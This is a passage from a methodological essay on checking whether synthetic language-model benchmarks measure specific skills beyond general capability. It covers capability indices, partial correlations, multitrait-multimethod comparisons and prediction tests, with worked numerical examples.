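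When the measure is a component computed from a battery of benchmarks, a model with one missing result can't be scored on that component unless the researcher estimates the result. Old benchmarks in the battery also stop distinguishing the best models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index was designed for incomplete tables. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

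$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steep slope, scores rise quickly from near 0 to near 100% as capability increases. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the known scores as closely as possible.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score 33% and GPT-5 should score 88%. The zero point is arbitrary, and the paper sets it at the difficulty of WinoGrande. The public index uses the same method but a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

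Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable values if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The paper's data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing.

Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six benchmarks explained more than the index, but each of those comparisons rests on at most 13 models. The index is probably a better proxy for general capability than a single benchmark, though comparing models released years apart inflates all these percentages.

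The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. The index therefore misses patterns such as "Claudiness". Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. So if the collection included many tests of long documents, the index would partly measure skill with them.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value even if it excels in its own field. It also warns that some scores come from developers, who may choose the flattering ones and can train for particular benchmarks. Because the program fits everything jointly, new data can shift the values of old models, so a study needs to give the date of the copy it used. The four-score minimum excludes many of the small open models that researchers use to validate synthetic tasks.

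### Compute and release date

When developers hadn't published a model's training compute, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the capabilities score, so it was a very good proxy for the score in that sample.

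Parameter count and training compute aren't tests, so unlike benchmarks, they can't share a question format, a subject or leaked answers with the tasks under study. But they don't reflect differences in data quality or later training. They also stay the same, as does release date, whether a model is set to reason briefly or at length, even if its scores differ widely.

The same amount of compute also produces more capable models in later years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, although their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. At constant compute, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year, so two models trained three years apart with the same compute would differ by about 0.9 units, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A study that pools models from several years therefore needs to control for both compute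 and date.

Release date alone is a weak control, because a developer often releases a small model and a large one on the same day. In Krakauer's data, the first component stayed strong after he removed the time trend. The date is still useful for checking whether a correlation comes mainly from comparing old models with new ones.

### Parameter count on a large leaderboard

Kearns shows how much of the general factor parameter count removes in practice. He used 4,395 open models, with fewer than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles. They include detecting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and recognising a shape from its drawing code. For each subtask he fitted an S-shaped curve,

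$$B = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log n - \beta)}}$$

where *B* is the accuracy, *n* the number of parameters and *c* the accuracy of pure guessing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the steepness and position of the curve. He then subtracted each model's predicted accuracy from its actual accuracy and computed the rank correlations between the residuals.

After the adjustment, the mean correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. So most of what the subtasks have in common remains.

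In the one-factor model, a fall in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that the logarithm of parameter count has a loading of about 0.69 on the general factor. One of the thesis's factor analyses gives the same figure, since parameter count explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor and the square root of 0.47 is about 0.69. After an adjustment this weak, two tasks with loadings of 0.90 and no link beyond the general factor would still correlate at 0.69, so controlling for model size does little to rule out general capability as the explanation for a correlation.

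Kearns claims that the general factor is mostly model size. He bases this on a "structured capabilities model", a factor analysis in which five capabilities underlie the 19 scores and each capability depends on the logarithm of parameter count. The analysis also transforms the scores so that they follow S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis, while the two largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41% and 36%.

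But the dominant factor had split before he added parameter count. A version with the transformed scores and no information about size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%, so the transformation seems to have caused the split, not model size. The factors in his models can also correlate, so a general dimension may remain in those correlations.

The evidence on fit is mixed. Adding parameter count improved AIC and BIC, two indices that reward good fit and penalise complexity, but made measures of absolute fit slightly worse. The improvement in AIC and BIC may show only that size helps to predict scores, which was already accepted.

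Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time and estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18. He fitted a line on the 80% of models that did worst on the hidden subtask, then predicted the scores of the best 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and its error was lower on 12 of the 19 subtasks. Kearns claims higher predictive accuracy in the thesis's abstract, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.64). A paired test on the published errors, which suits the design better, gives *p* ≈ 0.18. One subtask, on working out when someone was free, accounts for 70% of the total difference.

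The third method in that comparison, which used parameter count alone, had an average error of 3.56, more than twice that of either alternative. A strong model's scores on other puzzles predict its score on a new puzzle far better than its size does.

### Using several proxies to estimate the factor

If a researcher knew the proxy's loading, the correction would be easy. Dividing each task's correlation with the proxy by that loading gives the task's own loading, and the partial-correlation formula then works as intended. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed loading. In the opening example, where the true loading is 0.80, assuming 0.85 gives a partial correlation of 0.33 instead of zero, and assuming 0.78 gives −0.28.

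A latent-variable model estimates the loadings from the data. Structural equation modelling, the remedy Westfall and Yarkoni recommend, is one such approach. The researcher fits a factor model to several scores, rather than treating any measured score as general capability. The model lets the parts of the synthetic and natural task scores that the general factor doesn't explain correlate with each other.

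The simplest version needs only two proxies, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. If their specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the two tasks, every correlation is a product of two loadings, and the proxies' loadings cancel:

$$ab = \frac{r_{XZ_1}\,r_{YZ_2}}{r_{Z_1Z_2}}$$

If two proxies each have a loading of 0.80, they correlate at 0.72 with each task and at 0.64 with each other. The formula gives 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64, or 0.81, which equals the observed correlation between the tasks, so there is no sign of a specific link. Ordinary regression on one of these proxies would have left a partial correlation of 0.61.

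The proxies can be weak if the sample is large. Parameter count, with a loading of 0.69, and a benchmark with a loading of 0.80 then give the same answer. In a small sample, weak proxies make the estimate very unstable.

The assumption about specific parts matters more. If both proxies are mathematics tests, they correlate more strongly with each other than general capability alone would make them. If they correlate at 0.74 instead of 0.64, the formula gives 0.70, and the observed 0.81 wrongly looks too high. Proxies of different kinds, such as a knowledge test and parameter count, are less likely to share a specific part. Even then, size might directly help with particular skills, such as remembering rare facts. With four or more varied proxies, the researcher can fit a factor model to check whether one factor explains their correlations.

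### When the control removes too much

The opposite error happens when the control contains what the researcher wants to measure. Broad indices make this easy to overlook, because they often include the benchmark under test.

In the running example, the loadings are 0.90 and 0.85, and the index is the plain average of five benchmarks. The other benchmarks in the index have loadings of 0.81 and unrelated specific parts.

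| Control | Partial correlation, no specific link | Partial correlation, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability without error | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Five other benchmarks | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| The synthetic task and four others | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Both tasks and three others | −0.16 | 0.27 |

When the capability index includes both tasks, the specific link between them seems only about half as strong as it is. If there is no specific link, adjusting for the index creates a negative one, much as selecting models by their average on the two tasks can. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, a paper on how psychologists measure people's insight into their own performance, warns more generally that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the outcome can introduce bias as easily as remove it.

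The third row comes closest to the truth only because two errors happen to nearly cancel here. The index removes too little general capability, and it also removes some of the synthetic task's specific part.

The solution is to rebuild the index without either task. This takes minutes for a principal component, and Ho and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher can refit their scale too. Epoch AI's specialised indices for mathematics and software engineering also share benchmarks with its general index, so adjusting either one for the general index removes part of what it measures. The cybersecurity index has less of this problem because many of its benchmarks are not in the general index.

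A control can also measure too much of the target skill, even if it shares no questions with the benchmarks being compared. Suppose a developer has perfectly removed the effect of general capability, and the specific parts of the needle test and the report questions correlate at 0.5. The developer then adds a second long-document benchmark as a control, and its specific part correlates at 0.5 with each of the others. The partial correlation between the needle test and the report questions falls to 0.33. It would fall to zero if the added benchmark measured the shared skill perfectly.

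That zero would correctly indicate that the needle test adds nothing for someone who already has the other long-document benchmark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the needle test doesn't measure skill with long documents. Whether it measures that skill is usually what matters in a validation study, so the main control should cover many subjects and no long documents.

### Three controls and two placebos

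*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on how fine-grained the control is. It uses 3,811 models' answers to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills each question requires, and a clustering program merged the lists into 100 named skills, such as using the quadratic formula or keeping to a word limit. A neural network then estimated how well each model had mastered each skill.

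These estimates might only reflect how strong a model is overall. To check, the team computed the partial correlation, across models, between estimated mastery of a skill and accuracy on questions the network hadn't seen in training. They did this for each of the 41 skills with at least ten such questions, using three controls in turn.

They also ran a placebo test of the first two controls. They shuffled the labels that assigned unseen questions to skills, but only within each benchmark, so that each skill kept the same number of questions from each benchmark. The shuffle paired mastery of a skill with accuracy on mostly unrelated questions, so a good control should bring the correlation close to zero.

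| Control | Mean partial correlation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | none given |

More than 60% of the 0.35 appears even with the wrong questions, so it is weaker evidence for specific skills than it would seem without the placebo. This is probably because overall accuracy doesn't capture a model's particular strength in a subject such as mathematics. A model with that strength does well on any set of mathematics questions, whatever skill they are labeled with. The second control removes this advantage, and its placebo is about zero.

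The fall from 0.35 to 0.135 therefore looks worse than it is. The distance between the real figure and the placebo is 0.13 with the first control and 0.155 with the second, so the evidence for specific skills hardly changes. (Partial correlations don't subtract exactly, and the placebo uses one training run where the real figures average five, so this is a rough comparison.)

The 0.021 is harder to interpret. The mastery estimates may contain nothing beyond subtask accuracy, but many skills overlap heavily with particular subtasks, so controlling for subtask accuracy may also have removed variation in the skills themselves. The evidence supports Arda and colleagues' limited conclusion that their estimates capture more than overall and benchmark-level accuracy but can't be separated from subtask accuracy.

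The paper also reports a correlation of 0.73 between mastery and accuracy. This correlation compares different skills within one model, so it isn't the baseline to use before controlling for general capability. It can be high simply because some skills are easier than others for every model.

### What to report

Since each control errs in its own way, a developer who claims task-specific validity should report several, all computed on the same models:

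1. the raw correlation;
2. the partial correlation after removing parameter count or training compute, along with release date if the models span more than a year or so;
3. the partial correlation after removing a broad index that contains neither task and no close relative of either;
4. the partial correlation after removing that index and the most similar existing benchmark.

The third figure is the main one, and the developer should choose its index before seeing the results. It also helps to publish the regression and the list of benchmarks in the index. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that researchers may write that they controlled for a variable when they did not.

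Each adjusted figure needs a placebo for comparison. For a needle test, this could be a short trivia quiz put through the same calculation. In the opening example, with a proxy that has a loading of 0.80, a quiz with no specific link to the report questions gets a partial correlation of 0.61. If the needle test also gets 0.61, the result is no evidence of a specific link. With a specific link of 0.5, the needle test would get 0.80, and the developer could cite the difference as evidence of that link.

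The placebo has to depend on general capability about as much as the synthetic task does. A quiz with a loading of 0.60 would have a partial correlation of only 0.32, which would make the needle test's 0.61 look specific when it isn't. Using several placebos with different loadings is safer than using one, and takes little extra work if the models already have scores on other benchmarks.

If the synthetic task beats its placebos on the third figure but not on the fourth, the developer can still claim that the task measures something beyond general capability. The existing benchmark also measures that, so the reason to prefer the synthetic task is its lower cost.

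## Statistical tests for a task-specific link

Partial correlations need a measured proxy for general capability, and every proxy has some error. Psychologists have an approach that needs no proxy because it compares correlations with one another. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) notes that a test score reflects both a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. It recommends measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods.

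In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence, whose subtests included memory for faces and sense of humour. Campbell and Fiske reprint the correlations for three of these subtests and three from a test of mental alertness. The social subtests correlated at 0.28 on average with one another and at 0.33 with the alertness subtests that used a different kind of task. The data therefore did not support social intelligence as a separate trait, even though its subtests all correlated positively.

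### Matched and mismatched pairs

Here the traits are skills, and the two methods are synthetic (program-generated) tasks and natural ones. Suppose a developer measures retrieval with a synthetic needle test and natural questions about long documents, and arithmetic with generated sums and natural financial calculations.

Give both synthetic tasks a loading of 0.90 and both natural tasks a loading of 0.85, and let the specific parts correlate at 0.5 within each matched pair and at zero elsewhere. The correlations are then:

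| Synthetic task | Document questions | Financial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.88 | 0.765 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.88 |

General capability contributes 0.765 to all four correlations. Subtracting the average mismatched correlation from the average matched correlation cancels that contribution and leaves 0.115, which comes entirely from the task-specific links.

The cancellation works only if the loadings are suitable. Write $a_R$ and $a_A$ for the loadings of retrieval and arithmetic, and $b_D$ and $b_F$ for those of the document questions and financial calculations. With no specific links at all, the matched average minus the mismatched average is

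$$\frac{a_R b_D + a_A b_F}{2} - \frac{a_R b_F + a_A b_D}{2} = \frac{(a_R - a_A)(b_D - b_F)}{2}$$

This is zero if the two synthetic tasks have equal loadings, or if the two natural tasks do. Otherwise general capability can look like a specific link. The next table shows a case with no specific links and loadings of 0.50 for retrieval, 0.95 for arithmetic, 0.60 for the document questions and 0.95 for the financial calculations.

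| Synthetic task | Document questions | Financial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The matched pairs now correlate more strongly by an average of 0.08, about two-thirds of the difference that the real links produced. If the two natural tasks swapped loadings, the difference would be −0.08, and general capability could hide a real link.

Campbell and Fiske's criterion is stricter than a comparison of averages. Each matched correlation has to be higher than every mismatched one in its row and column. The second table fails because retrieval correlates more strongly with the financial calculations than with the document questions. Apart from sampling error, a general factor with positive loadings cannot produce a passing table by itself. Retrieval would pass only if the document questions had a higher loading than the financial calculations,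 and arithmetic would pass only if the reverse were true.

But the strict criterion can also reject a real link. Suppose retrieval has a loading of 0.90, the document questions 0.60 and the financial calculations 0.95. Even with a specific link of 0.5 between retrieval and the document questions, the two correlate at only 0.71, while retrieval and the financial calculations correlate at 0.855.

Multiplying the correlations instead of averaging them solves the problem of unequal loadings. If a single general factor explains everything, the product of the two matched correlations equals the product of the two mismatched ones, because each loading appears once on each side:

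$$r_{RD}\,r_{AF} = r_{RF}\,r_{AD}$$

Both products are 0.27 in the second table, but they are 0.77 and 0.59 in the first. Checking whether the products are equal is another way to apply Spearman's rule of proportional columns. Random measurement error also cancels, because it shrinks both products by the same factor.

The products don't cancel a second broad dimension. For example, if models that reason at length do better on both arithmetic tasks but on neither retrieval task, the matched product will be larger even if the two retrieval tasks share nothing. A developer who wants evidence about retrieval alone can replace the financial calculations with a natural task that needs neither skill, such as translating letters. Only one of the four pairs is then matched, and the comparison becomes the two-proxy formula from the discussion of capability proxies, with the arithmetic and translation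 tasks as the proxies.

### Testing the difference

A gap between 0.88 and 0.765 may be due to chance. Researchers often make the mistake of judging such a gap by whether only one of the correlations is significant. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* gives an example with 120 observations, where a correlation of 0.180 differs significantly from zero and one of 0.179 does not, even though the two are almost equal.

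The developer needs to test the difference itself. Retrieval's correlation with the document questions and arithmetic's correlation with them share a task and come from the same models, so their sampling errors are related. Williams's test, from 1959, takes this into account:

$$t = (r_{RD} - r_{AD})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{RA})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,\Delta + \bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{RA})^3}}$$

Here $r_{RA}$ is the correlation between the two synthetic tasks, $\bar r$ is the average of the two correlations under comparison, and

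$$\Delta = 1 + 2\,r_{RD}\,r_{AD}\,r_{RA} - r_{RD}^2 - r_{AD}^2 - r_{RA}^2$$

The result follows a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom if the two correlations are equal in the population. In the first table, $r_{RA}$ is 0.81. With 12 models, *t* is 1.18 and *p* is 0.27. With 30 models, *t* is 2.05, almost exactly at the threshold for significance. About 55 independent models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

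Williams's test has several alternatives, including one that Steiger published in 1980. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), a paper on a free software package for these tests, reports that no test is best in all circumstances. The choice often matters little. In the paper's worked example with a shared variable, all the *p*-values lie between 0.005 and 0.0061. Williams's test also works for Spearman correlations if the researcher first converts the scores to ranks. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, did this and also resampled its participants to put an interval around the difference between the two correlations. With language models, the researcher should resample whole model families, because Williams's test assumes independent observations.

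A simpler procedure uses both matched pairs at once. It subtracts each model's standardised arithmetic score from its standardised retrieval score, subtracts its standardised financial-calculation score from its standardised document-question score, and correlates the two differences. A positive correlation means that models with an advantage in synthetic retrieval over synthetic arithmetic tend to have the corresponding advantage on the natural tasks. In the first table this correlation is 0.50, and about 30 independent models give an 80% chance of detecting it, the same number a partial correlation needs with a perfect proxy. The subtraction also removes anything that raises both synthetic scores equally, such as practice with program-written prompts.

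However, this correlation doesn't show which pair of tasks is linked. It would still be 0.25 if only the arithmetic tasks shared a specific skill. Williams's test on the document questions is specific to retrieval, but it needs more models and works only if the two synthetic tasks have equal loadings.

Many validation studies are far too small for either procedure. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on five kinds of task about confidence and error, such as judging how likely their own answers are to be right. Such a test should measure more than how much a model knows. Scores on the probe had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge exam, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so the probe could be unrelated to general knowledge or nearly interchangeable with it. The models also come from only about five training lineages,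 so the real uncertainty is greater.

Oliveira does not claim external validity for the overall score. The paper also reports correlations with four other benchmarks, each of which lacked published scores for two to four of the eight models. Oliveira filled the gaps with estimates based on model family and capability, which the paper acknowledges raise those correlations. Anyone trying to rule out general capability should leave such gaps empty.

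### Matching 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the matching test to 53 models from 31 families, using 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They assigned each benchmark to one of 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, mostly by what its developers said it measures. Then they compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks of the same concept with the average between benchmarks of different concepts, and resampled whole model families to get confidence intervals.

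For capability benchmarks, matched pairs often correlated no more strongly than mismatched ones. This agrees with the results of Gevers and Daelemans for commonsense tests. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept.

Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with their ranks on reasoning benchmarks than with their ranks on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that BBQ may measure reasoning. A developer who had compared BBQ only with other bias benchmarks could not have found the stronger correlation with reasoning.

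The findings set a high standard for synthetic tasks, because they show that sharing a label with a natural benchmark is weak evidence of sharing a skill. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. The labels are broad, and two good tests of "reasoning" may cover different kinds of it. Averages over many pairs are also hard to interpret because benchmarks load unequally on general capability.

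The results on format matter when choosing mismatched tasks. If the needle test and the document questions both require an exact short answer, some models may lose marks on both by adding a polite introduction. The financial calculations should then also require exact short answers, so that the mismatched pair shares this source of error.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives each language model a single ability and another that gives it a separate ability on each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and checked which statistical model better predicted whether those answers were right. If separate abilities predict better, the benchmarks measure at least partly different things. But if a single ability predicts just as well for the needle test and the document questions, general capability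 could be the reason. The developer would have to check whether a single ability also predicts as well for a mismatched pair.

Measurement error can also distort the comparison, since a short, noisy matched test can show a weaker correlation than a long mismatched one. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring each trait with several indicators and estimating the correlations between the underlying traits. It then formally tests whether the average matched correlation exceeds the average mismatched one. Its example uses 25 combinations of trait and school subject and data from 18,047 people. No developer has that many independent language models, so one with 40 would do better to lengthen the short test.

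### Deciding in advance what should correlate

The result can depend on which pairs the researcher treats as matching. Thorndike's 15 correlations counted against social intelligence, but when Campbell and Fiske regrouped them by kind of task, they supported two other traits, vocabulary and comprehension, whose correlations of 0.47 and 0.48 exceeded the mismatched values of 0.29 to 0.40. A developer with ten synthetic and ten natural tasks has 100 pairs to choose from, and after seeing the results could easily find a grouping that passes the test.

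*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should write down the theory before they build the benchmark. A nomological network, which Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955, lists the abilities in a theory, the tasks that measure them, and the relations that should hold between them. A term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in this network. The researcher then checks whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

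Freiesleben compares this with two other accounts of what makes a test valid. On Borsboom's causal account, the ability must exist and cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, since researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours to identifiable parts of a network. On Messick and Kane's account, a test is valid if there is enough evidence for a particular interpretation or use of its scores. This avoids the question of whether the ability exists, but gives little help in defining "reasoning".

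Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Because the theory includes general capability, a positive correlation between retrieval and arithmetic is expected. The network has to predict which correlations will be higher than the general factor alone would make them.

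It is doubtful, as Freiesleben acknowledges, that a theory of human abilities suits language models, and the network may need to change. But using such a theory keeps terms like "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning, which matters because people will read "good at reasoning" as they would for a person.

Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term can be defined by its relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that networks of these relations are sparse in psychology because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas running more tasks on the same models is easy. More tasks add relations to the network, but they don't make each correlation more precise, because the correlations are computed across models. Running 20 tasks on 12 models gives 190 correlations, each estimated from only 12 models. For a synthetic task, a small network with a few predictions fixed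 in advance is probably more useful than a rich one that no available sample can test.

### Does the synthetic score improve predictions?

A different kind of test asks whether the synthetic score helps to predict natural scores that the researcher has kept hidden. The comparison is between a prediction from a general index alone and one from the index and the synthetic score together. It can be done in seven steps:

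1. Choose the natural task, the benchmarks in the index, the type of regression and the smallest improvement worth having before looking at the results. The index should contain neither task and no close relative of either.
2. Sort the models into families, and divide the families into about five groups, called folds.
3. Set one fold aside. Using only the remaining models, compute the averages and standard deviations for standardising the scores, and fit the weights of the index.
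4. On the same remaining models, fit one regression that predicts the natural score from the index, and another that uses the index and the synthetic score.
5. Apply the standardisation, index weights and regressions, all unchanged, to the models in the hidden fold. Record the squared error of both predictions for each model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with each fold hidden in turn.
7. Average the difference between the two squared errors, and resample whole families to get an interval.

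Fitting the index once on all the models would let the hidden models influence the weights that turn their own scores into predictions, even though the index contains neither task. The test would then no longer show how well the method works on new models. Hiding whole model families keeps close relatives of the hidden models out of the training data.

In the running example, with a perfect index and a specific link of 0.5, the typical error (root mean square) falls from 0.53 to 0.46 standard deviations of the natural score. With a small sample, a real link can go unnoticed or even make predictions worse, because the regression has to estimate one more number. For ordinary regression on *n* training models with normally distributed scores, adding the synthetic score lowers the expected error only if its partial correlation with the natural score exceeds

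$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

That is 0.33 for 12 training models and 0.19 for 30. A failure to improve predictions therefore says little in a small study.

An improvement doesn't prove a specific link either, because the index measures general capability with some error. With the index of five other benchmarks from the earlier example, a synthetic task with no specific link would still lower the squared error by about 6%, so this test needs placebos too.

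### Twelve benchmarks, two verdicts

*One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Zhu, examines whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. It uses a test of structure and a test of prediction, which give opposite answers. None of the twelve benchmarks was included to validate a synthetic task, but the same two tests could be applied to one.

Zhu copied the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. After removing sparsely tested benchmarks and models, Zhu had 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, one of them the questions on long company documents. Four of the twelve count as economic:

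- GDPval, in which judges compare work products from paid professions;
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line;
- τ²-Bench, in which a model serves a simulated customer with the help of software tools;
- τ³-Banking, a version about banking procedures.

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from these. The analysis plan fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds. According to the file records, it predates the data by 59 minutes, but Zhu deposited it publicly only later.

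The scores were very close to one-dimensional. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. In a factor analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the factors explain together. (With a single factor, that share would be 100% by definition.)

Zhu then adjusted for release date, much as Kearns adjusted for parameter count, which most developers of leading models no longer publish. Zhu ran a linear regression of each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are consistent with no drop. Zhu had set the threshold at 15 points and reports that the hypothesis was not supported.

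The size of the drop depends on which rows count as models. Zhu had planned to use one row per base model. Under that rule, 89 models remained, the first factor's share was 90.2%, and adjusting for date lowered it by 24.1 points, well above the threshold. For 58 models with known training compute, the drop was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute. Later models really are better, and the date adjustment removes that progress along with everything else that changes over time, so what remains isn't a purer measure of ability.

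The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. But two non-economic benchmarks, a harder set of command-line tasks and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded on it at 0.82 and 0.69, more strongly than two of the economic ones. The factors also correlated at up to 0.72. It would be hard to call this an economic factor even if parallel analysis had kept it.

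In the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors refitted within each fold. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The reduction was 0.038 with only one row per base model, so duplicate settings don't explain the improvement.

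These results come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the average did, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. Ridge is probably more reliable here, because the tree methods had larger errors than ridge when both used only the average, and 96 rows is little data for tree methods. But the plan didn't name a method in advance, and the conclusion depends on which one Zhu chose.

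Part of the improvement may come from better weights rather than from more dimensions. A plain average gives a noisy benchmark the same weight as a precise one, and a regression on three factors can correct for that. This correction would help with almost any target, and the factors did improve predictions for seven of the eight benchmarks outside the economic group. A single index with the best possible weights would have been a stricter comparison. The first factor could not serve as that index, because it explained only 11% of the variance by itself.

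### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests can disagree because they differ greatly in what they can detect. Parallel analysis required an eigenvalue above 1.57 to keep a second factor. Twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first component accounts for 9.53 of it, which leaves 2.47, or about 0.206 per benchmark. Even if the four economic benchmarks shared all of their remaining variance, their factor would have an eigenvalue of only about 4 × 0.206, or 0.82, which is below the threshold.

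Removing release date raises the largest eigenvalue an economic factor could have, but only to about 1.4 if date explains half of the first component and nothing else. These figures are rough because the benchmarks differ in how much variance they have left over. Still, with 96 configurations, parallel analysis could hardly have detected even a strong economic factor. The prediction test, by contrast, detected an improvement of less than 4% of the variance.

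Zhu concludes that a claim of validity should state which test it rests on. For this kind of data, the arithmetic suggests a stronger conclusion, that when one factor dominates, failing to find a second factor is very weak evidence about whether a small group of benchmarks shares a specific skill. For one synthetic task and one natural task, the limit is even lower, at 2 × 0.21, or 0.41.

### Adapting the two tests to a synthetic task

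Zhu proposes the two tests as a protocol for benchmark builders. The builder first removes the effect of release date from all the scores, fits a factor analysis, and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The builder then holds out the new benchmark's scores and checks whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict them better than the average of those benchmarks does. Passing both tests would mean that the benchmark adds a new construct, while failing both would mean that it only measures progress again.

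Zhu's test of prediction has to be reversed for a synthetic task, with the natural task as the target and the synthetic score as the additional predictor, as in the seven steps above. In Zhu's version, the new benchmark is the target, so a needle test could pass just because existing benchmarks predict it well. That wouldn't show that the needle test helps predict performance on company reports. Both regressions should include release date if the models span more than a year or so.

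The index also has to leave out benchmarks closely related to either task. Zhu, however, kept the other three economic benchmarks as predictors of GDPval, so the study doesn't show whether economic benchmarks contain information that the rest of the leaderboard lacks. Zhu says that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

Counting factors helps little in the structural test when only two benchmarks could share the skill. The developer can instead fit the kind of latent-variable model that Westfall and Yarkoni recommend and test whether the task-specific parts of the two scores are positively correlated. With several tasks of each kind, the developer can look for a separate factor for the skill, but both synthetic and natural tasks have to load on it. If only the synthetic tasks do, the most likely explanation is their shared format.

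Finally, the developer should repeat the prediction test with a mismatched natural task as the target. If the needle score improves predictions for the financial calculations as much as for the document questions, it is probably making up for a weak index. An improvement for the document questions alone would be much better evidence that the needle test measures something specific to them.

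## Experiments that hold general capability fixed

Partial correlations and the tests in the last section use finished models, so the researcher has to estimate and remove differences in general capability. An experiment can avoid most of those differences. The researcher takes one base model, or trains several models with equal data and computing power, and changes something that should affect the target skill. If the synthetic and natural scores then rise or fall together while scores on unrelated tasks don't change, general capability is an unlikely explanation.

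### Three scores before and after a change

Suppose a developer makes four altered versions of the same base model. The table gives invented changes in each score, in percentage points.

| Change to the base model | Needle test | Report questions | Trivia quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on long documents | +18 | +9 | 0 |
| No access to text more than 4,000 tokens back | −40 | −14 | 0 |
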